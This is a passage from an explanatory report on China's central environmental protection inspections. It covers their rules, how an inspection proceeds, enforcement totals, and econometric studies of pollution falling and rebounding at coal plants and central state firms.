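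The rules became public in June 2019, when the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued provisions on the inspections. Xinhua's *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《中央生态环境保护督察工作规定》* (2019) gives the full text. The provisions created a leading group to run the inspections, with an office in the environment ministry. The group's members come from eight bodies, including the Central Organisation Department, the national audit office and the top prosecutor's office. Every province should expect a regular inspection in each five-year term of the Central Committee. The first round covered only provinces, but the provisions also list for inspection ministries with important environmental duties and central state firms whose operations have a large environmental impact.

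The second round ran from 2019 to 2022 in six batches. The third began in November 2023, according to Xinhua's *China deploys five teams for latest batch of environmental inspections* (2026).

Xinhua's *China rolls out new regulations on eco-environmental protection inspections* (2025) reports that regulations replaced the 2019 provisions in May 2025. The general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council had issued the provisions, but the two bodies issued the regulations themselves, which *new round of central environmental inspections under upgraded rules* describes as a higher legal status. In Xinhua's *进一步健全生态环境保护督察工作体制机制* (2025), an official from the inspection office explained the main changes. The leading group now works under the Politburo and its Standing Committee, the Party's highest decision-making bodies. The regulations also name the environment ministry as a body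 that teams can inspect, although it houses the office that organises the inspections.

Provinces run a second tier of inspections, which covers cities, provincial departments and firms owned by the province. A provincial team may therefore inspect a company owned by the government it works for. Central teams have a similar conflict when they inspect firms owned by the central government, but not when they inspect provincial firms.

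The legal scholar Chen (2023) argued in *生态环境保护督察规范体系及其构造探析* that the inspections were both political and legal and needed fuller legislation at central and provincial level. The Code has supplied some of that legislation since August 2026, but the inspection teams' influence probably still comes mainly from the Party's control over appointments.

Two other documents from 2026 tied the inspections more closely to careers. Under Xinhua's *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《美丽中国建设成效考核办法》* (2026), the leading group also heads the assessment of each province's environmental performance. The revised liability rules, in Xinhua's *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《党政领导干部生态环境损害责任追究办法》* (2026), keep lifelong liability for Party and government leaders. The rules extend to the heads of state firms only "by reference", meaning that authorities should use them as a guide in such cases.

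### An inspection step by step

Karplus and Wu report that preparation starts about two months before the team arrives. Under the 2019 provisions, a team's head must be a serving or recently retired official of provincial or ministerial rank. The deputy head is a serving leader of the environment ministry, and the Central Organisation Department vets both. Most other members come from the ministry's inspection bureaus, with outside experts where necessary. Members must stay out of inspections where their posts, home regions or official duties create a conflict of interest, and they rotate between assignments. This makes it harder for them to form the lasting ties that Tirole warns about.

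The team then asks other central bodies for leads and makes preliminary checks. In the first round, the provincial government learned the details of the visit no more than six weeks ahead. Of the officials and plant operators Karplus and Wu interviewed in Hubei and Shandong, the earliest to find out had six weeks' notice, but most heard only a few days before the team arrived. Even a few days would be enough to switch on a scrubber, so the inspection as a whole does not surprise the plants.

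A central inspection team spends roughly a month in a province. It makes unannounced visits to plants and goes secretly to cities and counties to look for problems. It also interviews Party and government leaders one by one, copies files and meeting records, and gathers evidence on particular cases. It can demand written explanations and summon leaders over serious problems.

Residents can complain to the team by telephone or post. In October 2026 the phone lines were open from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., according to Xinhua's *第三轮第七批中央生态环保督察全部实现督察进驻* (2026). The team merges duplicate complaints and passes them to the authorities under inspection. In the first round, the city environmental bureau checked each complaint and decided what to do, while the team supervised. A complaint could therefore go to a bureau that had been protecting the plant in question, but the central team also had a copy and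 could check the bureau's answer.

After leaving, the team writes a report and shows its findings to the inspected body for comment. The leading group reviews the report and sends it to the Party centre and the State Council. The team formally presents its findings only after they approve the report. Since 2025, a separate group has also had to review the report before it goes forward. Inspectors may not announce conclusions or penalties on their own authority, and they face discipline if they hide a problem or miss a major one they should have found.

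The inspected body can use the comment stage to correct mistakes, but also to argue for softer wording. The current discipline rules for inspectors, *中央生态环境保护督察纪律规定*, are meant to limit this by requiring the report to reflect fully any serious problem that the team has verified.

The inspected body must then write a rectification plan that responds to each finding. In the first round, cities had 30 days to submit their plans to the State Council, and provincial leaders published the approved plans and, later, progress reports. Under the 2025 regulations, the head of the inspected body is personally responsible for the plan. The inspection office keeps a list of tasks and makes spot checks. If progress is poor, the office can send a formal letter, criticise the body publicly, summon its leaders or arrange a special inspection.

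Discipline is a separate process. The team prepares case files on officials who may have failed in their duties and sends them to the Party's discipline commission, the Central Organisation Department, SASAC's Party committee or the inspected body itself. Suspected crimes go to investigators and prosecutors, and claims for environmental damage go to the provincial government. Since 2025, the inspected body's rectification plan has also had to include a plan for disciplining officials, and the body has had to report on both together.

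### Why local protection gives way

Each level of government in China normally supervises only the level directly below. A mayor who protects a refinery therefore has to worry mainly about provincial officials, who may want the refinery's output just as much. Central teams can go straight to the city or county and collect evidence there. Karplus and Wu describe such intervention as otherwise rare.

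The team is also led by someone of provincial or ministerial rank, so it can summon a mayor, which a city bureau chief cannot do. The 2019 provisions direct teams to look for illegal interference in environmental cases, so a district head's phone call asking to have a penalty dropped could itself become a finding.

Inspection results go to the departments that decide promotions, so protecting a polluter can hurt a mayor's chances of promotion even if the polluter's fine stays the same. The mayor may still be rewarded more for growth, but can no longer assume that the pollution will stay hidden. The inspections therefore act against both collusion and unequal goals.

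The inspections have less effect on the punishment itself. The 2019 provisions bar inspection teams from handling the specific problems of the bodies they inspect, so the bureau still imposes the fine and the local government still decides whether to close the plant. A province may also receive the files on its own officials. It has to discipline those officials under central supervision, but it can influence who takes the blame.

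For central state firms, local protection is only part of the problem. Case files on their managers can go to SASAC's Party committee, so much of the outcome depends on SASAC, the owner whose priorities Eaton and Kostka blamed for central protectionism. But the leading group has much more authority than SASAC, and it can demand a response that a city bureau could not.

### What the first round produced

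The table's first-round totals come from official statistics cited by Shen and colleagues. The later totals come from *New guideline bolsters green inspections* (Hou 2025) and include the 2018 return visits.

| | First round | First round and return visits |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | About 135,000 | 212,000 |
| Firms punished | About 29,000 | Over 40,000 |
| Fines | 1.43 billion yuan | 2.46 billion yuan |
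| Average fine per firm | About 49,000 yuan | About 60,000 yuan |

The average for the first round is:

1,430,000,000 ÷ 29,000 ≈ 49,000 yuan

The average fine in the first inspections was about half the legal minimum for discharging pollutants above the standard, and lower than the average of roughly 66,000 yuan for all environmental penalties since 2015. The teams brought far more attention from Beijing, but the typical punishment was still small. If the two sets of totals count the same things, the return visits added about 1 billion yuan in fines on some 11,000 firms, or roughly 90,000 yuan each. Either authorities had become stricter or they were dealing with more serious cases.

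The average is probably low partly because many cases began with complaints from neighbours. People notice smells, smoke and noise from a nearby workshop more easily than invisible sulphur dioxide from a power station. Karplus and Wu found that residents did not tend to complain more about dirtier coal power plants. A team that relies on complaints may therefore spend much of its time on small businesses.

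The totals do not separate state firms from private ones, so they cannot show whether state firms received their share of the 29,000 punishments or whether the inspections reduced any leniency towards them. A breakdown by ownership would still lack a denominator, the same problem that makes the 2016 shutdown figures so hard to interpret.

Authorities also detained 1,527 people and held 18,199 officials accountable in the first round. Of these officials, 875 (under 5%) held at least the rank of a county head, an average of 28 for each provincial-level region. The share may be low because superiors passed the blame down to their staff, but junior officials also far outnumber senior ones and handle most individual cases. "Held accountable" can mean anything from criticism to dismissal, so the total is a poor measure of how severe the consequences were.

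The threat of discipline gave officials another reason to order blanket closures. The 2019 provisions made such closures in response to an inspection an offence, alongside lying to inspectors and retaliating against people who complain. In May 2025, the inspection office wrote to the bodies it was about to inspect, warning them against sudden shutdowns staged for the inspectors, according to *new round of central environmental inspections under upgraded rules*.

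### The second and third rounds

By August 2026, the third round had covered all 31 provincial-level regions and the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation that runs farms, businesses and towns in Xinjiang. At a briefing that month, the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, gave totals for all inspections since 2015. China Net's *中国发布丨中央生态环境保护督察已实现三轮全覆盖督察* (2026) reports that the inspections had dealt with more than 380,000 complaints, publicised 349 major cases and assigned 6,475 rectification tasks.

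Subtracting the 212,000 complaints from the first round and its return visits leaves about 168,000 for the second and third rounds together. This apparently steep fall may mean that residents had less to complain about, but they might also have lost faith in the hotlines or found that ordinary complaint channels had improved. Officials may also have changed what they count as a complaint.

The figures for the sixth batch of the third round depend heavily on the definition used. Between May and June 2026, teams in seven provincial-level regions and the Xinjiang Corps received 34,896 complaints, according to Xinhua's *第三轮第六批中央生态环境保护督察全面完成督察进驻阶段工作* (2026). They accepted 27,504 as valid, merged duplicates, and passed 20,154 to the inspected authorities. The authorities had closed or partly closed 12,059 of these, about 60%, by the time the teams left.

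The eight areas averaged about 4,400 complaints received, almost exactly the first-round average per region, but only about 2,500 complaints passed on, which is 42% below that average. It is unclear which comparison is right, because Shen and colleagues describe the first-round total of 135,000 as complaints received, while Karplus and Wu describe it as cases investigated. The areas also differ in population. The 2026 batch included Tibet, which has few people, and Guangdong, the most populous province.

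The sixth-batch announcement gives no totals for fines, detentions or disciplined officials, so its results can't be compared directly with the best-known results of the first round. It warns officials not to use discipline as a substitute for fixing the problem. The teams also requested fewer documents and interviews to reduce the burden on local staff. The totals may be missing partly because the approach was less punitive, but authorities could also have imposed penalties without including them in the announcement.

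The seventh batch, in October 2026, had a narrower purpose. Two regular teams spent a month at the housing and agriculture ministries, which supervise matters such as urban sewage and farm pollution. Three special teams spent about two weeks investigating pollution in caves, sinkholes and valleys across seven southern and central regions. None of the five teams was assigned a central state firm.

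One of the seven regions was Guangxi, where a regular team had finished work only in June. A province can therefore receive another central team within months, even though regular inspections come years apart. The special teams had no complaint lines for residents, so their findings depended more on their own investigations.

By 15 November, the two regular teams had accepted 607 valid complaints and passed on 382, according to Legal Daily's *第三轮第七批中央生态环保督察完成督察进驻阶段工作* (2026). The ministries had closed or partly closed 249. The batch's on-site stage was over by 16 November, but the reports and rectification plans were still to come.

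Huang told the August briefing that the inspections had greatly reduced the most serious and blatant violations. The accompanying totals of complaints, fines and assigned tasks don't establish this, because they can all increase when inspectors work harder, even if factories emit as much as before. Closed cases are also weak evidence, since the inspected authorities report them and the official totals combine complete and partial closures. Testing Huang's claim requires pollution readings from before and after the teams' visits.

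## Before-and-after studies of the inspections

Air pollution changes with the weather, the season and the demand for electricity, so it may fall after an inspection team arrives for reasons unrelated to the inspection. To account for this, researchers mainly use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in pollution in places the teams visited with the change elsewhere over the same weeks. The first round suits this method because the teams inspected the provinces in five groups over nearly two years.

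### Inspected and uninspected cities

Karplus and Wu studied 973 coal power plants in 89 cities across six provinces. For each plant, they used weekly average sulphur dioxide readings from the nearest public air monitor between May 2014 and May 2018. Few plants had smokestack data from before the inspections. In Henan province, where they could compare the two sources, the air monitor readings closely tracked the smokestack readings.

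Their raw averages show how the method works. The figures are in micrograms of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre of air.

| | Before the inspection | During the inspection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants in inspected cities | 30.0 | 21.3 | −8.7 |
| Plants in other cities | 30.2 | 34.4 | +4.2 |

The difference-in-differences is:

−8.7 − 4.2 = −12.9

If pollution in the inspected cities would otherwise have risen as it did elsewhere, the inspections lowered it by 12.9 micrograms, not 8.7. These averages don't account for the season or differences between plants. After adjusting for both, Karplus and Wu estimate that pollution fell by about 22 to 24% during inspections (25 to 27% on a logarithmic scale).

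The method assumes that pollution around the two groups of plants would have followed the same trend without the inspections. This did not quite hold in the raw data, because pollution around plants about to be inspected was already falling relative to the others. Karplus and Wu therefore gave more weight to comparison plants that resembled the inspected ones in features such as ownership, age and earlier pollution, which removed most of the difference in trend.

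The order of the visits also has to be unrelated to pollution. That is plausible for most provinces, since every province was visited and Beijing told them little in advance. It is less plausible for Hebei, the pilot province, which had seven of China's ten haziest cities in a 2016 ranking (Wu and Hu 2019, *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?*).

### How long the fall lasted

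Karplus and Wu also estimated how far pollution stayed below its earlier level after the teams left. The table shows their estimates, converted to ordinary percentages.

| Period | Sulphur dioxide compared with before the inspection |
|---|---|
| During the inspection | 22% lower |
| Weeks 0–11 after it | 16% lower |
| Weeks 12–23 | 9% lower |
| Weeks 24–36 | No significant difference |

The paper's introduction says that pollution returned to its earlier level within about two months, which matches a simple comparison of city averages. The more careful estimates in the table suggest it took about half a year.

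The published version of the study, *Dynamic responses of SO(2) pollution to China's environmental inspections* (Karplus and Wu, 2023), reports slightly better results than the 2019 working paper. It compared inspected cities only with cities that the teams had not yet reached. The working paper's comparison group had included cities from earlier batches, where pollution dipped while teams were working elsewhere, which made the inspections look less effective than they were. In the published version, sulphur dioxide was 25 to 52% lower during inspections, and 54 to 62% of the fall later reversed.

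If pollution around a plant falls from 100 to 75 and 54 to 62% of that fall later reverses, pollution climbs back to about 90, so some of the improvement remains. Researchers cannot use this comparison to follow plants for long, because no uninspected cities were left after September 2017.

Karplus and Wu found that sulphur dioxide fell by more than 10% a year on average between 2015 and 2018, which they attribute to much stricter emission standards for power plants. The inspections produced a temporary extra fall on top of that trend, so when their effect faded, sulphur dioxide returned to the declining trend rather than to its 2015 level.

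### Scrubbers switched on and output postponed

A power plant can do little to cut its emissions in five weeks except run the equipment it already has or burn less coal. About 79% of the plants had a scrubber before the inspectors came. To see whether the plants had also cut output, Karplus and Wu looked at nitrogen oxides around the 769 plants with no equipment for removing them. At these plants, nitrogen oxide emissions rise and fall with electricity output.

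Nitrogen oxides fell by 3 to 7% during the inspections, although not all of these estimates are statistically significant. These figures may overstate the cut in the plants' own emissions, since Karplus and Wu note in a 2020 draft that vehicles also emit nitrogen oxides and that inspections may have reduced traffic near the plants. After the inspections, nitrogen oxides rose to 3 to 6% above their earlier level for nearly six months. The plants were paid according to annual production schedules, so they could postpone output until the inspectors had gone.

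Sulphur dioxide fell much more than output, so most of the reduction must have come from running scrubbers. The 2020 draft cites an estimate that running them costs a generator the equivalent of a quarter of its profit margin, which gives operators good reason to turn them off when the inspectors leave.

The rebound also helps explain why the plants had been polluting. Karplus and Wu conclude that managers knew how to control emissions but normally had too little reason to do it. If managers had not known how, the inspections might have taught them, and pollution would have stayed low.

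Ignorance in Beijing cannot fully explain the rebound either, because the ministry could see from the automatic air monitors that pollution was rising again. Karplus and Wu therefore question the common view that self-interested local officials hold back a determined central government. Beijing may have been unable or unwilling to keep up the pressure. They suggest that it may also have wanted the inspections to reveal where people were angry about pollution, to show that it was acting, or to direct blame towards local officials. Their data cannot show which of these motives mattered.

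Because most plants already had scrubbers, spending on new equipment is a poor guide to whether inspections worked. A state firm that invested little after an inspection might have started running the scrubbers it already had. Inspections also last only weeks, whereas a major upgrade takes much longer to pay for itself. Karplus and Wu think that tougher requirements to install scrubbers, together with incentives to run them continuously, would achieve more than brief periods of pressure.

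### State plants after the inspectors left

Plants owned by central or provincial bodies cut sulphur dioxide emissions about as much as other plants did during the inspections. This is evidence against a very soft budget constraint, under which a state plant would leave its scrubber off even during an inspection. It also suggests that the managers of high-ranking state firms respond to the central government when it is monitoring them.

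The difference appeared after the teams left. In the first 12 weeks, sulphur dioxide was only 13% below its earlier level around central and provincial plants, but still about 18% below it around other plants. The gap then disappeared.

Karplus and Wu suggest that managers of high-ranking plants were more confident they would escape punishment once only the city bureau was watching. Managers of city-owned plants may have needed longer to find out whether their own regulator had become stricter. This explanation fits Eaton and Kostka's account of central protectionism. Karplus and Wu also cite a 2019 news report that officials in Hunan province were afraid to tackle violations by central state firms.

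However, the evidence for a difference between owners is much weaker than the evidence for the overall fall and rebound. The gap is significant only at the 10% level, so chance could plausibly explain it. Chinese cities have about five air monitors each, while the cities in this study have about 11 coal plants each, so many plants must share a monitor, sometimes with a plant that has a different type of owner. This would tend to hide real differences between owners, including any during the inspections themselves.

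Scrubbers complicate the comparison further. Karplus and Wu estimated how far pollution stayed below its earlier level around plants with scrubbers and, separately, around plants without them. The table converts their results for the first 12 weeks after an inspection.

| Owner | With a scrubber | Without a scrubber |
|---|---|---|
| Central or provincial body | 12% lower | 33% lower |
| City or county | 15% lower | 20% lower |
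| Private | 14% lower | 28% lower |

Among plants with scrubbers, results look almost the same for all three types of owner. Central and provincial plants stand out mainly because those without scrubbers stayed much cleaner. If high-ranking state plants were more likely to have scrubbers, part of their faster rebound could be due to their equipment rather than their ownership.

Plants without scrubbers kept pollution down for longer, which is also odd. Karplus and Wu suggest that regulators may have treated an installed scrubber as a sign of good performance and watched those plants less closely. Differences between provinces could be another reason, since Guangdong and Hubei have 21% of the plants in the study but 44% of those without scrubbers.

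Plant size seems a less likely explanation, because plants with scrubbers rebounded faster than plants without them in every size group, though the difference was greater among larger plants.

### Are these really central state plants?

The high-ranking group in the working paper consists of 166 central plants and 168 provincial ones, although people sometimes cite the paper as evidence about central state firms. Provincial plants outrank the city bureau but answer to the provincial government, which the central team is there to inspect. If the provincial plants caused most of the faster rebound, the result would be little evidence about firms that answer to Beijing.

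The abstract of the 2023 version says that pollution rose faster at state plants accountable to the central government than at those accountable to a city or lower level. This central group may include provincial plants, because the 2020 draft's abstract also refers to plants accountable to the central government, but its analysis combines them with provincial ones. The safest reading is that pollution rebounded faster at state plants ranking above the city level, with no firm evidence that central plants differed from provincial ones.

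The published version offers another explanation for the gap. City and county plants may have reduced their output after the inspections. Pollution around them would then have stayed lower even if they had switched off their scrubbers as quickly as other plants did.

### Complaints and punishments by owner

The working paper also breaks down punishments by type of owner, which is rare. Residents complained about 27% of the coal plants, with nearly the same rate for every type of owner. The table shows what happened to the plants that received complaints.

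| Owner | Plants with a complaint | Ordered to correct a fault | Shut down | Officials held accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central government | 47 | 23 (49%) | 0 | 5 (11%) |
| Province | 47 | 31 (66%) | 1 | 11 (23%) |
| City or county | 41 | 20 (49%) | 0 | 4 (10%) |
| Private | 128 | 76 (59%) | 4 | 20 (16%) |

In the three state groups combined, 55% of plants received an order to correct a fault, compared with 59% of private plants. A gap this small could easily be due to chance. Four of the five shutdowns were at private plants, but five cases are too few to establish a pattern.

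Authorities acted most often against provincial plants, so leniency does not rise steadily with rank either. These figures compare plants within one industry, so they are more informative than the 2016 shutdown count. But they do not account for how serious each complaint was, and they describe enforcement while a central team was watching. A city bureau that treated a central plant like any other that month might not have done so a year earlier.

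Plants that received a complaint cut sulphur dioxide by about 7% more than others during the inspection, but the extra reduction did not last.

### Large firms' violations before and after

Shen and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that a campaign can change behaviour permanently if the government repeats it at unpredictable intervals, because firms and officials then have to consider the next inspection. They call this a "regularized campaign".

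The invented power plant described earlier shows what the threat of another visit would have to achieve. The plant saves 600,000 yuan a month by leaving its scrubber off and risks penalties of 2 million yuan. It will therefore run the scrubber only if the chance of being caught and punished exceeds 30%:

600,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.3

That chance was 10% in an ordinary month and 72% during an inspection. The prospect of a return visit only has to keep it above 30%. It could do so if the bureau expects the next team to go through its records and hold officials responsible for violations they ignored.

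To test their theory, Shen and colleagues checked whether firms that produced more of their city's industrial output, and had broken the limits more often up to 2016, still did so in 2017 and 2018. They counted how often each firm's daily average for particles, sulphur dioxide or nitrogen oxides exceeded the limit, using 16,870 yearly observations from six heavily polluting industries.

| Period | Coefficient on share of city output | Standard error | Extra violations for each additional percentage point of output |
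|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | 0.0662 | 0.0203 | About 7% |
| 2017–2018 | 0.0021 | 0.0147 | About 0.2%, not significant |

Before the inspections, a firm whose share was ten percentage points higher would have had nearly twice as many violations, if the relationship holds over that range. Afterwards, a firm's share made no measurable difference to its violations. The change is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

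The link weakened gradually from 2016 and was no longer significant in 2018, when most provinces had no team present. It had appeared mainly in cities whose Party secretary was in the first two years of the job. Shen and colleagues argue that local leaders enforce important policies more vigorously as they approach their next promotion, so polluters have more room to bargain early in a leader's term.

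This could mean that the inspections ended the special treatment of economically important firms. But the study has no uninspected comparison group, so any other nationwide change after 2016 could also have produced the result. Shen and colleagues decided against using difference-in-differences because the teams inspected whole provinces at a time, while the study compares firms within the same province, and because yearly data are too coarse to detect the effect of a visit late in 2016.

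The "before" and "after" periods also don't match the inspection dates exactly. Teams had visited 16 of the 31 provincial-level regions by the end of 2016, which counts as "before", and reached the other 15 partway through 2017, which counts as "after". Shen and colleagues got similar results when they left out both years, so this is probably not a serious problem.

A more important complication is that large firms may have continued to commit more violations than small ones after the inspections, even though a firm's share of the local economy no longer seemed to matter. In the same estimates, the coefficient on a firm's total output rose from 0.054, which was not significant, to 0.143, which was weakly significant. The gap between locally important and unimportant firms could also have closed because the unimportant ones committed more violations.

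The results also do not show what happened to state firms as a group, because the study compares firms only with others of the same ownership type. The coefficient on output share could have fallen to zero even if bureaus had continued to favour every state firm equally.

### Conflicting results on city air

Two studies of city air differ on whether the inspections reduced sulphur dioxide. Both use regression discontinuity, which tests for a sudden change in pollution on the day the inspectors arrive. This method compares pollution in the same place just before and just after that day, so it does not need data from uninspected cities.

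Wu and Hu used about five months of daily data and controlled for weather and holidays. They found that the inspections reduced carbon monoxide and both fine and coarse particles but had no significant effect on sulphur dioxide, while nitrogen dioxide rose. The overall improvement in air quality faded within about two months.

Wu and Hu think officials concentrated on particles because the central government judged local air quality by particle levels. This fits the theory that officials neglect whatever their superiors do not measure, but the fall in carbon monoxide does not fit it.

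Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, found almost the opposite using daily data for 285 cities from 2013 to 2019. The air quality index, which combines six pollutants, fell by 2.7 points when the teams arrived, or about 3% of its average, but this result is only weakly significant. They also used difference-in-differences to follow each pollutant for a year after the teams left. Sulphur dioxide and coarse particles rose slightly in the first month but were lower in each of the next 11. The inspections had no such consistent effect on fine particles or carbon monoxide, two of the three pollutants that improved in Wu and Hu's study.

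Feng and colleagues suggest that firms rushed to make up lost production and later adopted cleaner methods, but they have no data on individual firms to support this. Their timing also conflicts with that of Karplus and Wu, who found that sulphur dioxide was lowest during the inspection and had returned to normal about half a year later.

The year-long improvement is open to doubt because sulphur dioxide was falling quickly across China under stricter standards, and after September 2017 no uninspected cities were left to show how much it would have fallen anyway. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the statistical controls remove the national trend. Other estimates in the same study suggest that the controls may not remove all the effects of season and weather. For example, ozone was lower than expected in the fifth month after an inspection and much higher in the sixth, which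 is hard to attribute to enforcement.

The estimates for the day of arrival have weaknesses too. In Feng and colleagues' data, temperature, rain and wind also changed significantly around that day. They controlled for the weather, but these changes still make it harder to isolate the inspectors' effect. Both studies also fitted very flexible curves to the pollution trend, which can hide a real jump or create a false one.

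Some plants knew the inspection team was coming and could have switched on their scrubbers early. A study that looks for a sudden change between the days just before and just after the team arrived may therefore miss part of the effect.

Where the studies measured air also matters. Wu and Hu measured it across whole provinces, where homes, small boilers and other factories also emit sulphur dioxide, while Karplus and Wu chose monitors close to power plants. A large change at the plants could be hard to see in a provincial average. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Karplus and Wu's simple comparison of cities across the country also shows sulphur dioxide falling during inspections.

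Feng and colleagues also found that air quality improved more in cities that scored above average on an index of healthy relations between government and business, which rewards officials for helping firms without taking favours from them. This suggests that the inspections depended on honest local officials to carry out the work. If the inspections had worked mainly by breaking up collusion, air quality should have improved most where collusion was most common. However, they estimated the effects separately for high- and low-scoring cities and did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

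### Weeks, years and return visits

Karplus and Wu's rebound and Shen and colleagues' lasting change are easier to reconcile, partly because they cover different lengths of time. Suppose that a plant's pollution follows the path in Karplus and Wu's estimates, with a five-week inspection and a return to normal after 24 weeks. Its average for the year would be lower by about:

(5 × 22% + 12 × 16% + 12 × 9%) ÷ 52 ≈ 8%

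So even a temporary effect would show up in yearly data for 2016 or 2017. Shen and colleagues' only real evidence that the change lasted comes from the 2018 data.

The two studies also measure different things. If a plant increased its emissions after an inspection but stayed within the limit, Karplus and Wu would record a rebound, while Shen and colleagues would record no violation. If all firms rebounded by the same proportion, the gap between important and unimportant firms would not reopen.

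Firms' expectations may also have changed between the two studies. For Hebei and the next two batches, the 36 weeks that Karplus and Wu followed ended before Beijing announced in December 2017 that inspections would be repeated regularly. Managers there could reasonably have treated the inspection as a single event, whereas managers in 2018 knew the teams would return.

The 2018 return visits partly test this idea, and the results are not encouraging. *Local official and polluter accountability in China's environmental inspections*, a 2023 doctoral thesis by Karplus's co-author Wu, found that pollution around coal plants fell by 35 to 39% in the first round but that the return visits had a weaker effect. Wu attributes this to plants having learned how serious the campaign really was, which suggests that repeated inspections can teach firms that they have little to fear, as well as that the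 inspectors will be back.

Wu found that pollution gradually returned to its earlier level after the first round. This makes it less likely that a weaker effect means plants had stayed clean and had less to improve.

In one possible exception, Wu found that direct attention from the central government to firms that outrank the city may have prolonged the effect of the return visits. This fits the idea that such firms respond to Beijing but not to the city bureau, and suggests that inspecting provinces may be the wrong way to reach them.

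Wu also found that residents filed fewer complaints about air pollution during the return visits in cities where pollution had gone back to its earlier level after the first round. Complaints may therefore have fallen in later rounds partly because residents were disappointed, rather than because the air was cleaner.

The third round has found old problems in places that the first round had covered. A team visited Inner Mongolia in 2016, and in 2020 the regional government ordered coking companies to complete major emission upgrades or switch to cleaner technology by the end of 2023. In June 2025, China Daily reported that a new central team had criticized the authorities in Wuhai, a coal and coking city in the region, for their handling of these requirements. The prospect of another visit had not been enough to prevent these problems in Wuhai, but one city is too little evidence to judge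 how well repeated inspections work in general.

Better use of smokestack data might make the threat more credible between visits. J-PAL's *Environmental inspections for pollution regulation enforcement in China* describes a study of 297 large firms in which the economists Douglas Almond and Shuang Zhang are testing whether giving inspectors firms' hourly emissions data changes which firms they inspect and reduces local air pollution. If inspectors act on the data and pollution falls, a lack of usable information was part of the problem. If nothing changes, the more likely obstacle is that inspectors have too little power or reason to act.

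## Inspections of the central state firms themselves

When a central team inspects a province, it puts pressure on local governments, which cannot give orders to central state firms. Since 2019, teams have also inspected some of these firms directly. They question each firm's leaders about pollution at all its subsidiaries, wherever the plants are.

### The firms inspected so far

The second round of inspections covered six central state firms. *Does Targeted Environmental Regulation have Governance Effectiveness?* (Mao, Shi and Li, 2025) gives the dates and the results published by the time it was written.

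| Firm | Date of announcement | Rectification completed | People held accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Minmetals | 10 July 2019 | 41 of 48 tasks | Not given |
| ChemChina | 13 July 2019 | 41 of 46 tasks | Not given |
| China National Building Material | 31 August 2020 | 34 of 46 tasks | Not given |
| Aluminum Corporation of China (Chinalco) | 31 August 2020 | 162 of 204 measures | 76 |
| China National Gold | 26 August 2021 | 120 of 191 measures | 74 |
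| China Nonferrous Metal Mining | 26 August 2021 | 15 of 22 tasks | 89 |

The third round has included more prominent firms. In October 2024, inspection teams went to the oil companies CNPC and Sinopec, the chemicals group Sinochem, and China National Chemical Engineering, according to Xinhua's *China kicks off fresh round of environmental inspections* (2024). In May 2025, teams went to three power generators, Huaneng, Datang and State Power Investment Corporation. Xinhua's *China launches first environmental inspections under new regulations* (2025) describes these inspections as the first under the upgraded rules.

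Six oil and power companies accounted for 62% of the violations in Eaton and Kostka's database. The second round of inspections included none of them, and the third included four: CNPC, Sinopec, Huaneng and Datang.

Even so, these 13 firms are a small share of the total, since SASAC had 98 firms under it in 2018. *China launches new round of central environmental inspections* (Hou, 2026) and Xinhua report that neither of the 2026 batches included a central firm. A province is inspected every five years, but the head of a central firm may reasonably expect to leave the post without facing an inspection.

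### How a company inspection differs

Mao and colleagues describe three stages of inspection: a general review of the group, closer inspection of selected targets, and analysis of the findings. Inspectors check whether the group has a working environmental management system and whether it supervises its subsidiaries. Because a central firm's plants are scattered across the country, mobile teams visit some of them while other inspectors go through the group's files.

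A central firm's rank protects it much less from a central inspection team than from a city bureau. The senior officials who led the teams in May 2025 came from the national legislature and its advisory body, according to *new round of central environmental inspections under upgraded rules*. In 2022, the teams reported to a group under a vice-premier.

Discipline, however, stays largely with the owner and the firm. The second-round teams referred 158 matters for discipline, and the authorities held 3,371 people accountable for them. SASAC and the six firms dealt with 23 of the matters and held 336 people accountable, about 15 per matter, compared with about 22 elsewhere. This gap could reflect leniency, since SASAC and the firms were judging their own people, but the matters may also have differed in seriousness.

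Of the 3,371 people, 1,615 held the rank of county head or higher. Mao and colleagues do not give a separate figure for the central firms, so it is unclear from the totals whether the blame fell mainly on group executives or on the managers of individual mines and plants.

### Two copper mines at Daye

The best-documented case is Daye, a copper company in Hubei province that belongs to China Nonferrous. A team inspected the group from 26 August to 26 September 2021. Daye's own account of the rectification (2024) covers two of its mines.

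At the Fengshan mine, the company had not built a ditch to keep rainwater out of its tailings pond, which holds the waste left after ore processing. Rain ran into the pond, mixed with the waste and flowed into the Yangtze. The total discharge exceeded the limit. The Chimashan mine had stopped production years earlier, but the company had fallen behind in closing its tailings pond and restoring the land. It had also tolerated outsiders who processed ore there and dumped their waste illegally.

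In its rectification plan, China Nonferrous calls on managers to abandon the "mistaken" idea of putting operations and growth ahead of environmental protection. The company thus comes close to admitting what Eaton and Kostka had described. It also treats the clean-up as a test of managers' loyalty to the Party, a threat that might worry an ambitious executive more than a fine would.

Fengshan halted production on 10 September 2021, while the team was still inspecting the group. By Daye's account, the company then dug 3,150 metres of new ditches, upgraded its wastewater treatment and closed the tailings pond early. It finished the closure in June 2024, and the local government announced in August that it had removed the pond from its register. At Chimashan, the company demolished the illegal processing plant and the other disused buildings, and began monthly water tests at a nearby reservoir.

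Hou (2023) reports in *Firms punished for damaging environment* that 95 people were held accountable at China Nonferrous, slightly more than Mao and colleagues report. Twenty-nine of the 95 were held accountable for long-standing violations at Daye.

This is a better outcome than a scrubber that runs for a month, because a manager can switch off a scrubber when the inspectors leave but cannot easily reopen a tailings pond that the government has removed from its official list. However, the evidence for the other repairs comes mainly from the company, and China Nonferrous was not inspected in the October 2024 or May 2025 batches.

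### Minmetals and Chinalco

Minmetals was the first company to be inspected. In May 2020, ten months after the inspection began, the authorities published findings that the group had failed to make its subsidiaries obey the law. Caixin's *China Names and Shames Metals Behemoth for Environmental Violations* (2020) reports that Minmetals had ignored illegal pollution and emissions fraud for several years. Local bureaus had already imposed more than 120 penalties on the subsidiaries, and the inspection added a judgement against the parent company, which those penalties had not covered.

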